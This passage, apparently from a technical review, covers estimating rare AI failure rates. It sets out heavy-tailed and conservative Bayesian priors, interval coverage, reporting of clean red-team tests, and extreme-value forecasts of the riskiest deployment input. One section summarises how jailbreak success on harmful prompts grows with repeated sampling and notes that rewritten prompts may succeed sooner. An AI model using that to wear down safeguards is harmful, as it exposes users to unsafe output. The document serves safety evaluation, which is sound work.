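The upper tail matters when failures occur. Suppose the same analyst sees 3 failures in 300 tests, an observed rate of 0.01. That is a thousand times the centre of the prior, or six scale units above it. Before the tests, the chance of at least three failures was about one in 700,000 under the normal prior and one in 240 under the Student-t.

The posterior mode of the log rate is where the pull of the data balances the pull of the prior. With the rate on the natural log scale, the data pull upwards with strength

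3 − 297p/(1 − p)

If d is the distance from the prior's centre and σ is its scale, the normal prior pulls back with strength d/σ², and the Student-t prior with strength

(ν + 1)d/(νσ² + d²)

A prior scale of half a power of ten corresponds to σ = 1.15. At the observed rate, d is 6.9, so the normal prior has a pull of 5.2 and the Student-t prior has a pull of 0.53. Three failures can exert a pull of at most 3, so the normal prior easily outweighs them at that distance.

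| Posterior after 3 failures in 300 tests | Normal prior | Student-t prior, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mode of the log rate, as a rate | 0.00045 | 0.0082 |
| Mean rate | 0.0007 | 0.008 |
| Probability of a rate above 0.005 | 0.4% | 67% |

The normal prior's estimate of 0.00045 is hard to defend. At that rate, the chance of three or more failures in 300 tests is about 4 in 10,000, and the prior gave a similarly small probability to rates that high. The posterior mode is a compromise that neither the prior nor the data supports, as in the earlier example with a prior at 0 and an observation at 10. Three failures also can't move the mode above 0.00053, even if only three tests were run, because the normal prior's pull reaches 3 at 53 times its centre.

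A beta prior can shift even less in response to data. With a = 1 and b = 99,999, its mean is 0.00001 and its spread on the log scale is 0.56 of a power of ten, close to that of the normal prior. After the 3 failures in 300 tests, its mean is 4/100,300, or 0.00004. The prior in effect carries the weight of 100,000 earlier tests, so another 300 make little difference.

A power-law tail on the rate itself falls between these cases. A density that falls as 1/p^(1+c) becomes exponential on the log scale and exerts a constant pull of c, which has the same effect as ignoring c failures. With c = 1, the mode would be 0.0067, the value for 2 failures. For the prior's influence to vanish as its conflict with the data grows, its tail must be heavy on the log scale.

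The two priors give nearly the same estimate when the data are unsurprising. After 3 failures in 100,000 tests, the posterior mode is 0.000024 under the normal prior and 0.000023 under the Student-t.

A prior centred too high is less of a problem. Suppose the prior is centred on 0.01, with the same scale, and 100,000 tests produce no failures. The posterior mode falls to 0.00004 under the normal prior and to 0.000005 under the Student-t. The normal prior keeps the estimate somewhat higher, but the likelihood of seeing no failures falls so steeply at high rates that no reasonable prior can keep the estimate near 0.01.

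### Which source gives way

A conflict arises when two sources of information, such as the prior and the data, point to quite different values of the same quantity. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012) review 50 years of work on such conflicts in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*. According to Gagnon (2021), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, the idea of resolving conflicts with heavy tails goes back to Bruno de Finetti in 1961, and Philip Dawid in 1973 and Anthony O'Hagan in 1979 helped to give it a formal theory. Andrade and O'Hagan (2006), in *Bayesian robustness modelling of scale and location parameters using regularly varying distributions*, describe these results as sufficient conditions for rejecting one source in favour of the other.

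In the simplest case, the prior and the likelihood inform one unknown location. As the two move apart, the posterior approaches the one given by the lighter-tailed source alone. The likelihood of k failures falls like p^k towards low rates, which is an exponential tail on the log scale. A Student-t prior on the log rate has a heavier tail than that, so the posterior follows the data, while a normal prior has a lighter tail, so the posterior follows the prior.

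*Heavy tailed priors* (2011) shows the same behaviour on the logit scale. Its example fixes the observed log-odds at zero (a rate of one half) and gradually moves the prior further away. Under a Cauchy prior, the estimate returns to the observed rate as the conflict between prior and data grows. The posterior variance rises and then falls, so uncertainty is greatest when the conflict is moderate.

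O'Hagan and Pericchi write that the theory's results do not begin to cover models as complex as those in routine use. Gagnon assumes that the data are trustworthy and that only the prior may be wrong. But in a test of an AI model, three unexpected failures could come from a faulty grader or from test prompts much more hostile than ordinary use. With a Student-t prior, the estimated failure rate would still rise to fit them, so it makes sense to read the three transcripts before accepting a thousandfold increase.

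A formal check can first flag a conflict between the prior and the data. *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015) gives an example with pass-or-fail data and a beta prior. In a case without conflict, the check gives 0.71, and no other prior would make the data more than 1.42 times as probable. In a case with conflict, it gives 0.000006, and another prior could make the data 46,000 times as probable.

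### The Cauchy prior and its critics

*A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* (Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues, 2008) proposes the best-known heavy-tailed prior for probabilities. Logistic regression treats the logit of a probability as a constant plus the effects of inputs. After putting the inputs on a common scale, Gelman and colleagues give each effect a Cauchy prior with centre 0 and scale 2.5, and the constant a Cauchy prior with centre 0 and scale 10. If there are no inputs, the constant is the logit of the failure rate.

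They started from the information in half a success and half a failure. If θ is the logit, this has the form

e^(θ/2)/(1 + e^θ)

which is also the shape of the Jeffreys prior on the logit scale. It is close to a Student-t with ν = 7 and scale 2.5. They then lowered ν to 1 to allow for occasional very large effects.

That last step has a large effect when no failures have been seen. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the Student-t with ν = 7 gives about a 3% chance that the next million tests will also have none, as does the Jeffreys prior. The Cauchy with the same scale gives 53%, and the wider Cauchy for the constant gives 65%. These increases come entirely from the choice of prior, since the test results are the same in each case.

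Gelman and colleagues did not design the prior for rare failures. When they compared priors on 45 public datasets, a Cauchy with a scale of 0.75 predicted best on average, but they chose a scale of 2.5 to be more cautious. Depending on the dataset, the outcome occurred in 13% to 79% of cases, so the comparison provides little evidence about how the prior performs at rates of one in 100,000. The best ν was 4 for one dataset and 2 for another.

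The main objection to Cauchy priors concerns separation, when an input perfectly divides the successes from the failures. The data then don't limit the size of that input's effect, so the prior has to. *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* (Ghosh, Li and Mitra, 2015) proves that under Cauchy priors, an effect has no posterior mean if its input alone can separate the data with the dividing line at zero. Centring the inputs sometimes avoids this, but the posterior can still include implausibly large values.

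Ghosh and colleagues compared priors on a set of cardiac images with separation. They estimated two of the effects as 10.0 and 5.6 with Cauchy priors, 3.2 and 1.7 with Student-t priors (ν = 7), and 2.7 and 1.4 with normal priors. The Cauchy priors also predicted slightly worse, getting 27.3% of test cases wrong, compared with 25.7% for the Student-t and 25.1% for the normal. In a diabetes dataset without separation, the choice of prior made almost no difference. They recommend normal priors when there is separation, or Student-t priors with ν = 7 for analysts who also want robustness.

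A test with no failures is the simplest case of separation, because every outcome is the same and the data set no lower bound on the logit. Under a Cauchy prior, the logit's posterior mean is minus infinity. The failure rate itself still has a finite mean, so expected failure counts are also finite, but an average of the log rate would be meaningless.

These results suggest using a prior with a heavy upper tail and a light lower tail. The heavy upper tail lets unexpected failures override the prior, whereas a heavy lower tail would mostly add probability to failure rates too low for tests to check. In the running example, an analyst could use the Student-t with ν = 3 above 0.00001 and the normal below it, with half the probability on each side. The mode after 3 failures in 300 tests would still be 0.0082. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the chance of no failures in the next million would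 be about 3.5%, close to the normal's. This suggestion rests only on the arithmetic, since none of these papers tests such a prior on AI failure rates.

Assigning a separate probability to the failure being impossible needs even more care. If a prior puts 20% on a rate of exactly zero and spreads the other 80% according to the Jeffreys prior, 1,000 tests without a failure raise the probability of a zero rate to 93%, because the Jeffreys prior gives only a 1.8% chance of that result. If the other 80% followed the normal prior centred on 0.00001, the probability of a zero rate would barely rise above 20%. The apparent evidence for perfect safety comes from comparing a zero rate with a prior under which failures are probably common.

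### Do the intervals contain the true rate?

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets each of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate.

The most common 95% interval for a failure rate is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many observations are roughly normal. With 100 questions, these intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples were worse. If none or all of the observations are failures, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, also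 did poorly.

Two other methods stayed close to their stated coverage: the Bayesian interval from a uniform prior, and the Wilson interval, which calculates the standard error at each candidate rate instead of at the observed one. The exact method behind the rule of three gave wider intervals than necessary. When the questions came in related groups, only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage. The same difficulty arises in projections to deployment when failure rates differ between inputs.

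This is good evidence against the normal approximation in small evaluations, but weak evidence about rare failures. The main test drew its true rates from a uniform distribution, so only about one in 100 would have been below 0.01. This also gave the uniform prior an advantage, because drawing the true rates from the prior guarantees the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions, for which the Bayesian intervals tended to be too wide, but none of the fixed rates they tested was more extreme than 95%.

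The recommended Bayesian interval leaves out 2.5% of the posterior at each end. After 100 tests with no failures, it runs from 0.00025 to 0.036. If the true rate is one in 100,000, the tests will almost always find no failures, so the interval will almost always miss the true rate. For rare failures it is better to leave out the whole 5% at the upper end, so that the interval starts at zero.

### Reporting a clean test

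Kaur proposes a standard way to report red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. A developer would report the test's upper bound on the failure rate instead of stating that the model produced no harmful outputs. Zero harmful outputs from 520 prompts gives a 95% upper bound of 0.57%, or one in 174. Zero from 2,100 prompts, the largest of the eight test sets in the paper, gives 0.14%, or one in 701.

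The proposal also lists how many clean, independent tests support stronger claims.

| Claim | Rate of 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds of this rate against half of it fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |

The reporting template includes the exact number of failures and tests, what counts as one test, the number of responses per prompt, and how strongly failures are correlated across related prompts. It also includes how often the same procedure detects the harm in a model known to be capable of it. Without that figure, a result of no failures may only mean that the testers were not very good at provoking the behaviour.

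Kaur uses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 to show why the unit matters. The card reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is the rate users experience. Treating all 1,640 responses as independent would also be unsafe. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, samples the same prompts many times and warns that correlated responses make the stated uncertainty too small.

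Developers have not widely adopted this kind of reporting. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of failures and the exact number of tests. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) make a similar proposal for failed training runs in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*. They surveyed the model cards of 300 fine-tuned language models and found none that reported how often training fails. Their "recipe card" would list the number of runs, the number of failures and an exact 90% upper bound on the failure rate. For 59 runs, the bound is 3.8% with no failures and 11.0% with three. For five runs with no failures, it is about 37%.

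An upper bound is a good minimum standard because developers can report it without choosing a prior. It doesn't give the probability of a failure over the next million uses. Developers who want to estimate that probability should publish their prior beside the bound and repeat the calculation with a lighter and a heavier lower tail. If the answers range from 3% to 65%, as they did here after 1,000 tests without a failure, reporting the range is more honest than reporting any single figure. An analyst who cannot defend one prior can look for the worst case among many priors.

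## Bounding a failure rate when no single prior can be defended

An assessor who cannot defend a complete prior may still be able to defend one statement about it, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in 100,000. Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement. Conservative Bayesian inference uses the one that gives the least favourable answer to the assessor's question. Bishop and colleagues introduced the method in 2011 for assessing safety-critical software.

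### The worst prior for a claim

Suppose the assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate p is at most ε, and wants to claim that p is at most some larger value b. After n independent tests without a failure, the odds in favour of the claim are its prior odds multiplied by the ratio of two averages of (1 − p)^n, the first over the part of the prior at or below b and the second over the part above b.

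The worst prior makes these odds as low as possible. The probability θ has to lie somewhere between 0 and ε, and (1 − p)^n is lowest there at ε, so all of θ goes to ε. The remaining 1 − θ has to lie above ε. Any of it at or below b would support the claim, so all of it goes above b, and as close to b as possible, because those rates are the most likely to survive the tests. The posterior confidence in the claim is then

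θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) proves a more general theorem that reduces to this formula when there are no failures.

With θ = 0.9, ε = 0.00001 and b = 0.001, the two likelihoods after 1,000 clean tests are 0.990 and 0.368. The confidence is then 0.891/(0.891 + 0.037), or 0.960, and it rises to 0.994 after 3,000 clean tests. A run of n clean tests multiplies the odds by about e^(n(b − ε)) whatever the value of θ, so the result depends heavily on the starting odds.

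| θ | Confidence after 1,000 clean tests | After 3,000 | Clean tests needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 5,191 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 2,973 |
| 0.9 | 0.960 | 0.994 | 755 |
| 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.9995 | 0 |

The rule of three requires 2,995 tests without a failure for the same bound. The conservative method needs fewer if θ is above about one half and more if θ is below that. It cannot support a bound lower than ε, because nothing the assessor has stated rules out a rate of exactly ε.

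### Miles without a death

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to autonomous vehicles. A widely cited RAND Corporation study had calculated how far these vehicles would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers, who had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. RAND's method, which is the rule of three applied to miles, requires 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that an autonomous vehicle's rate is no higher.

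For the conservative calculation, Zhao and colleagues set ε at a hundredth of the human rate. With θ = 0.9 the requirement falls to 69 million miles, and with θ = 0.1 it rises to 476 million. The lower figure reflects a strong prior, since someone who is already 90% sure that a vehicle is a hundred times safer than a human driver needs only a little more evidence to be 95% sure that it is at least as safe.

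Deaths during testing change the comparison. These are the miles needed for 95% confidence in two bounds, with θ = 0.9 for the conservative method.

| Method | One death, bound of 4.12 per billion miles | 43 deaths, bound of 8.72 per billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| Classical test | 0.24 billion | 5.0 billion |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.95 billion | 6.3 billion |
| Uniform prior | 1.15 billion | 6.4 billion |
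| Conservative method | 3.9 billion | 79 billion |

The conservative figures are so high because the worst prior moves θ from ε down to the lowest rate the assessor considers possible, where a death is least likely and so counts most strongly against the vehicle being safe. Zhao and colleagues set this floor at one death in 10^15 miles, to allow for hazards such as a burst tyre. Without a floor, one death would reduce the confidence to zero. Raising the floor to one in 10^12 would reduce the requirement after one death from 3.9 billion miles to about 2.2 billion. As with the log-uniform prior, the answer depends heavily on a floor that can't be tested.

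The same thing happens in the AI example. If one of the 3,000 tests fails and the floor is one in a billion, the confidence that the rate is at most 0.001 drops from 0.994 to 0.0002. With a floor of one in a million, it drops to 0.15.

### A new city or a new version

Developers often change a system after testing it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to a vehicle that has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city and then moves to another. The same mathematics applies to a software update. If the assessor is certain that the change does not make the vehicle less safe, the old miles count in full and the vehicle needs no new ones. If the assessor is 99% confident, the vehicle needs about 19 million new miles.

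At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, which is more than the 69 million it took to support the claim in the first city. The requirement is higher because the assessor had 90% confidence that the vehicle met the target ε in the first city, but has no such direct statement about the second. More driving in the first city eventually makes matters worse, because an extremely good record there becomes evidence for the case in which the first city was unusually safe and the second is not. For a developer who retrains a model every few months, the probability that the new version is no worse may therefore matter more than the length of the old test record.

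### The chance of no failures in future use

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives the lowest possible probability of no failures in the next m uses when the assessor has stated only the probabilities that the failure rate lies in each of a few ranges.

The worst prior is different for this question. The most damaging failure rate is intermediate, and its value depends on n and m. A much higher rate would probably have caused a failure in the tests, so it has little posterior probability, while a much lower rate would cause no trouble later. Salako and Muhammad show that the worst prior moves probability as close to the most damaging rate as the stated ranges allow.

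One example compares the method with a uniform prior. Under that prior, 4,602 clean tests give a 99% chance of no failures in the next 46 uses. The conservative assessor keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The assessor then needs 46,861 clean tests to reach the same 99% chance. This is because the worst prior consistent with those probabilities puts nearly all of its probability at a single rate of about 0.00024, while the uniform prior spreads it over rates up to 1. If the range were divided more and more finely, the number of tests required would converge to the uniform prior's 4,602.

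Applied to the earlier example, with ε = 0.00001 and 1,000 clean tests, their formula gives these lowest possible chances of no future failures.

| Future uses | θ = 0.9 | θ = 0.5 | Uniform prior, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| 100,000 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00004 | 0.00002 | 0.001 |

For up to 100,000 uses, the worst-case probability of no failures is higher than the uniform prior's answer, because the uniform prior gives only a 0.001% probability to rates below ε. For a million uses, the worst-case probability is almost zero, because the assessor has not ruled out a rate of exactly ε, which would cause ten failures on average. A useful claim about a million uses would need a defensible belief about rates well below one in a million.

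### When the tests are not independent

All of these calculations assume that each test is independent of the others. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, replace this assumption with a model in which each outcome depends on the one before. If λ is the chance that a failure is followed by another failure, the chance of n clean tests is

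(1 − p) · (1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p))^(n−1)

With λ = p, the tests are independent and the probability of passing all n of them is (1 − p)^n. With λ = 1, the system either passes every test or fails every test, so the probability is 1 − p for any n. At a failure rate of 0.001, that is 99.9%.

Suppose the assessor gives a small probability δ to the possibility that outcomes are positively correlated. The worst prior puts δ just above b, with λ = 1. The confidence in the claim becomes

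θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ − δ)(1 − b)^n + δ(1 − b)]

provided that δ is no larger than 1 − θ. In the running example with θ = 0.9, a doubt of 1% has this effect.

| Clean tests | Confidence if independence is certain | Confidence with δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.960 | 0.954 |
| 3,000 | 0.994 | 0.984 |
| 10,000 | above 0.9999 | 0.988 |
| 100,000 | above 0.9999 | 0.971 |
| 1,000,000 | above 0.9999 | 0.004 |

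The confidence peaks at about 7,000 tests and then falls. After a million independent tests, even a rate of ε would probably have produced some failures, so perfect correlation becomes the best remaining explanation for the clean record. Salako and Zhao prove that the confidence eventually falls to zero for any positive δ, using a version of the method in which the assessor states a full prior for the rate. Allowing for negative correlation makes almost no difference when there are no failures.

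Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, obtain the same pattern from the weaker statement about θ and ε. In one example with 100,000 clean tests, a doubt of 0.35% raises the 99% upper bound on the failure rate from 0.000047 to 0.1. The collapse does not occur if θ is the probability that the software has no faults, and in the running example the confidence would then level off at 0.989. They consider fault-free software plausible for a simple reactor protection system but not for driving software that depends on machine learning.

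Low confidence in the bound does not mean that the system is expected to fail. If perfect correlation continued after release, a system that had passed its tests would keep passing. The danger is that the correlation ends at release, which Salako and Zhao suggest could happen because the tests may have been unusually easy or the grading procedure may have missed failures. For an AI developer, δ is therefore best read as the probability that the tests could not have revealed the problem. Checking the grading procedure on known failures can reduce this probability, but running more tests of the same type will not.

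### Priors that nobody holds

Salako and Muhammad take the stated probabilities to describe the assessor's beliefs, and use the worst-case prior only to show what those probabilities fail to exclude. This is their reply to the objection that no sensible person believes such a prior. In the simplest case, the prior allows only two failure rates, exactly 0.00001 and just above 0.001. Anyone who finds the result too pessimistic can add a further belief, along with the evidence for it.

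This is a good reason to treat the answer as a lower limit, but not as a forecast. The worst prior also depends on the question, so an assessor cannot reuse it in another calculation. Zhao and colleagues show that reusing it gives overly optimistic results. In the running example, after 3,000 clean tests, the worst prior for the bound gives an expected failure rate of 0.000016, but the highest expected rate consistent with the same belief is 0.000023.

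A heavy-tailed prior can give a much lower probability of a high failure rate from the same starting belief. Suppose an analyst uses a Student-t with ν = 3 on the base-10 logarithm of the rate, with a scale of 0.5, and centres it so that 90% of its probability is below 0.00001. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the probability of a rate above 0.001 is about 0.04%. The conservative figure is 4%, roughly 90 times as high. Doubling the Student-t's scale while keeping the 90% point fixed raises its figure only to about 0.1%. The figures differ because the Student-t spreads the 10% of its probability above 0.00001 mostly over rates not far above that value, while the worst prior puts all 10% just above 0.001.

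After one failure in 3,000 tests, the two methods disagree almost completely. The Student-t with a scale of 0.5 still gives 99.3% confidence that the rate is at most 0.001, which is reasonable because the observed rate is one in 3,000 and the prior is centred far lower. The conservative method, with a floor of one in a billion, gives 0.02% confidence in the same bound. That figure seems of little use for making a decision, so an assessor who expects occasional failures probably needs to state more than one belief.

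The conservative answer is easier to defend to a sceptical regulator because it has no centre, scale or ν to dispute. A developer choosing between two safeguards will usually learn more from the Student-t prior, provided that reasonable changes to the prior's shape don't change the choice of safeguard.

### Where θ comes from

Both methods need evidence from outside the test. Zhao and colleagues suggest taking a record of similar systems that passed similar checks, finding the fraction that later proved as safe as hoped, and lowering that fraction to allow for flaws in the record. For vehicles, they also suggest using evidence from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify without relying on machine learning. A language model's filters or access limits may serve a similar purpose, but θ has to describe the whole system, including the ways users might get around these protections.

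More targeted testing can also raise θ. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign that would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. One unsuccessful campaign multiplies the odds of safety by nine, which would raise θ from 0.5 to 0.9 if "safe" meant a failure rate of at most ε. Passive testing would take about 4,400 clean prompts to shift the odds as far when comparing a failure rate of 0.001 with one of 0.0005. Establishing the 90% and 10% is difficult because it requires trying the campaign on models whose safety is already known. Including the campaign's results in n as well would count the same evidence twice.

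When nobody can agree on θ, the assessor can solve the formula for the smallest θ that would support the bound, and report that. With ε = 0.00001 and independent tests, 95% confidence in a bound of 0.001 requires a θ of at least 0.88 after 1,000 tests without a failure, or 0.49 after 3,000. For 99% confidence, θ must be at least 0.97 or 0.84, respectively. A regulator can then judge whether the evidence gathered before the tests justifies a θ that high.

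## Projecting from tested inputs to a much larger deployment

A failure rate is an average of the elicitation probabilities of individual inputs, which may be nearly zero for most inputs and one half for a few.

The spread in failure rates across inputs matters when users try the same input many times, or when a developer wants to know how dangerous the worst input in a large deployment will be. If every use in deployment is a new input, drawn independently and sampled once, the chance of no failures depends only on the average failure rate, so the methods for a single common rate still apply.

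### Many attempts at the same input

Suppose elicitation probabilities follow a beta distribution with α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, which has a mean of 0.01. Half of the inputs have a probability below about 0.00006, while 2.4% have a probability above 0.1 and account for nearly 40% of first-attempt failures.

An input with elicitation probability p produces no failure in k independent attempts with probability (1 − p)^k. Averaging this over a Beta(α, β) spread gives the share of inputs that never fail in k attempts:

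Γ(α + β)·Γ(β + k) / (Γ(β)·Γ(α + β + k))

For large k, this is close to a constant times k^−α. The table compares the spread with the case where every input has the same rate, 0.01.

| Attempts at each input | No failure, common rate of 0.01 | No failure, Beta(0.1, 9.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 63% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 31% |

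Testers who sample each input once can't tell whether all inputs share a common failure rate or have rates that follow the beta distribution, because both give one failure in 100 tests on average. After 1,000 attempts at each input, almost every input would have failed at least once under a common rate, while nearly two thirds would still have no failures under the beta distribution.

The inputs that almost never fail determine the exponent. After k attempts, the inputs that haven't failed are mostly those with an elicitation probability below about 1/k. Near zero, the beta density is proportional to p^(α−1), so the share of inputs with probabilities below 1/k is proportional to k^−α. With α = 0.1, making ten times as many attempts produces a failure on only about a fifth of the remaining inputs.

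For a single input, the chance of having seen no failure falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Mixing inputs with different failure probabilities turns this exponential into a heavy-tailed power law, much as mixing normals of different widths produces a Student-t. When α is 1 or less, the average number of attempts before a first failure is infinite.

### Evidence for the power law

The same mathematics describes a model that tries a hard problem repeatedly until it gets a right answer. Levi (2024) derived the formula above for that case in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* and fitted it to published results on mathematics and coding. The fits put the equivalent of α at about 0.35, so with ten times as many attempts, about 45% of the previously unsolved problems remain unsolved.

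Levi also matched the curves fairly well with a different model, in which every problem is equally difficult but repeated attempts at the same problem are correlated. An average curve that follows a power law therefore does not prove that inputs differ in difficulty.

Results for individual inputs are more informative. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined 128 mathematics problems attempted by the Pythia family of language models, and 159 harmful prompts that earlier researchers had used repeatedly to try to jailbreak leading models (get past their safety training). On each problem or prompt, the measure of remaining failure fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as expected when attempts are independent and have a fixed probability of success, and only the average over problems or prompts followed a power law.

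Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that the link does not depend on the beta distribution. If the density of single-attempt probabilities is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero, the average falls as k^−b. Under mild conditions, an average that keeps falling as k^−b also implies a density of that form near zero.

Llama 3 8B was an exception in the jailbreaking data, but one that fits this account. Its share of prompts that had not yet worked fell faster than any power law. Every prompt succeeded within the sampling budget, so there was no group of very resistant prompts to slow the decline.

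### Fitting the spread from a limited number of samples

Researchers usually forecast the effect of many attempts by plotting the average result against the number of attempts on logarithmic scales and extending a straight line. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fitted a distribution to the single-attempt success probabilities and calculated the curve from it. A prompt that never succeeds in 1,000 samples has an estimated probability of zero, which can't be used to fit a power law, so they grouped the estimates into bins and fitted the number of prompts in each. In simulations with a known exponent, their estimate of the exponent had about a tenth of the relative error of the straight-line estimate. The straight-line method would have needed between 100 and 10,000 times as much sampling to reach the same accuracy.

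Several of the same researchers later found problems with both methods. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the straight-line fit treats the results at different values of k as independent and equally precise, although they all come from the same samples. A power law may also set in only at large k. If the share without a success is the sum of two power laws, a large term that falls quickly can hide a small one that falls slowly, even though the small one determines the long-run result.

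The binned fit is also biased. When Kazdan and colleagues tried it on 10,000 probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with 100 samples for each, it put too much weight near zero. This would make a safety forecast too optimistic, because it overstates the share of inputs that almost never fail. The earlier paper used the method only to estimate the exponent, and Kazdan and colleagues extended it to forecast the whole curve.

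Their replacement skips the estimated probabilities and works with the counts. If input i fails s times in b samples and its elicitation probability comes from a Beta(α, β) distribution, the probability of that count is

C(b, s)·B(s + α, b − s + β)/B(α, β)

where C(b, s) is the number of ways to choose s samples from b, and B is the beta function. Multiplying these probabilities over all inputs gives a likelihood, and the values of α and β that maximise it give the forecast. An input with no failures causes no difficulty, and inputs may have different numbers of samples. With between 1 and 100 samples per problem, Kazdan and colleagues forecast results for up to about 1,000 attempts and checked them against 10,000 real samples per problem. Their full method, which also chooses which problems to sample, did as well as or better than the older ones for every model, budget and number of attempts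 they tested.

The method chooses which problems to sample based on a calculation for a simpler estimator. If each problem's elicitation probability p were known, the best number of samples for a forecast of k attempts would be proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)), which is largest at p = 1/(2k). A forecast for 1,000 attempts should therefore take the most samples from problems that fail about once in 2,000 tries. Since testers don't know p in advance, the method keeps sampling whichever problem looks hardest and has had the fewest attempts. This helped a great deal in simulations with one very hard problem among easy ones, but on real data Kazdan and colleagues could not clearly separate its benefit from that of the better fit.

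These projections assume that attempts are independent and that an input's probability stays fixed. A user who rewrites a prompt after each refusal breaks both assumptions and may succeed much sooner than projected.

The forecast also relies on the shape of the beta distribution near zero, which testing barely constrains, as with a prior on a common rate. In the Beta(0.1, 9.9) example, about a third of inputs have a failure probability below one in a million. If those inputs could never fail, 1,000 attempts at each input would give almost the same data. The share of inputs with no failures would then level off at about 33%, but under the beta distribution it would fall to 16% after a billion attempts at each.

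### The riskiest input in a deployment

A developer may care more about the few inputs that fail often than about those that almost never fail. In a deployment of a million different inputs, the worst will typically be about as dangerous as an input that turns up once in a million, but the developer may have tested only 1,000.

Jones and colleagues forecast that input's elicitation probability by extending the pattern in the highest elicitation probabilities from the test. If every test passed, pass-or-fail results would show no pattern to extend, but an input can pass and still have a measurable probability of failing. The method has five steps.

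1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of the m test inputs, either by sampling many responses or by calculating the model's probability of one particular response.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and has no upper limit, so an extrapolated score always converts back to a probability below 1.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Estimate the share of all inputs that score at least as high as the i-th highest as i/(m + 1).
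4. Fit a straight line, log(share) = aψ + b, to the ten points by least squares.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, with a negative, and convert the score back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

To see the effect, suppose that the line passes through two convenient points. One input in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.001. The values of −log p are 9.21 and 6.91, so making the input ten times rarer multiplies −log p by 3/4. Three more factors of ten lead to one input in a million, for which

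−log p = 6.91 × (3/4)³ = 2.91

and p is about 0.054. That input would fail about once in 18 attempts, although nothing in the 1,000 tests was likely to fail more than about once in several hundred.

A straight line on this plot means that the scores have an exponential tail. A normal tail through the same two points gives a forecast of 0.025, half the straight-line forecast. The two tails differ much more in the share of inputs with an elicitation probability above 0.1, which is about 1.5 in 10 million with the exponential tail and about one in a billion with the normal tail.

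### Three types of tail

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that studies the largest of many observations. Its central theorem concerns the maximum of n independent draws from one distribution. If this maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, converges to a limiting distribution as n grows, that distribution must be one of three types.

- The Gumbel type arises from tails that fall roughly exponentially or faster without reaching a limit, and also from some that fall a little more slowly. The exponential, normal and lognormal distributions all belong to it.
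- The Fréchet type arises from power-law tails, such as those of a Student-t.
- The reverse Weibull type arises from distributions with a finite upper limit that they approach like a power law, such as the uniform.

A single formula covers the tails behind all three. The score that one input in n exceeds is

μ + σ(n^ξ − 1)/ξ

where μ and σ set the position and scale, and ξ sets the type. A positive ξ gives a power-law tail, with ξ = 1/ν for a Student-t. A negative ξ gives an upper limit. As ξ approaches zero the formula becomes μ + σ log n, which is the straight line of Jones and colleagues. These are the forecasts when each tail passes through the same two points as before.

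| Tail of the score | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit, ξ = −0.2 | 0.003 | 0.008 |
| Normal | 0.004 | 0.025 |
| Exponential, ξ = 0 | 0.006 | 0.054 |
| Power law, ξ = 0.2 | 0.013 | 0.51 |

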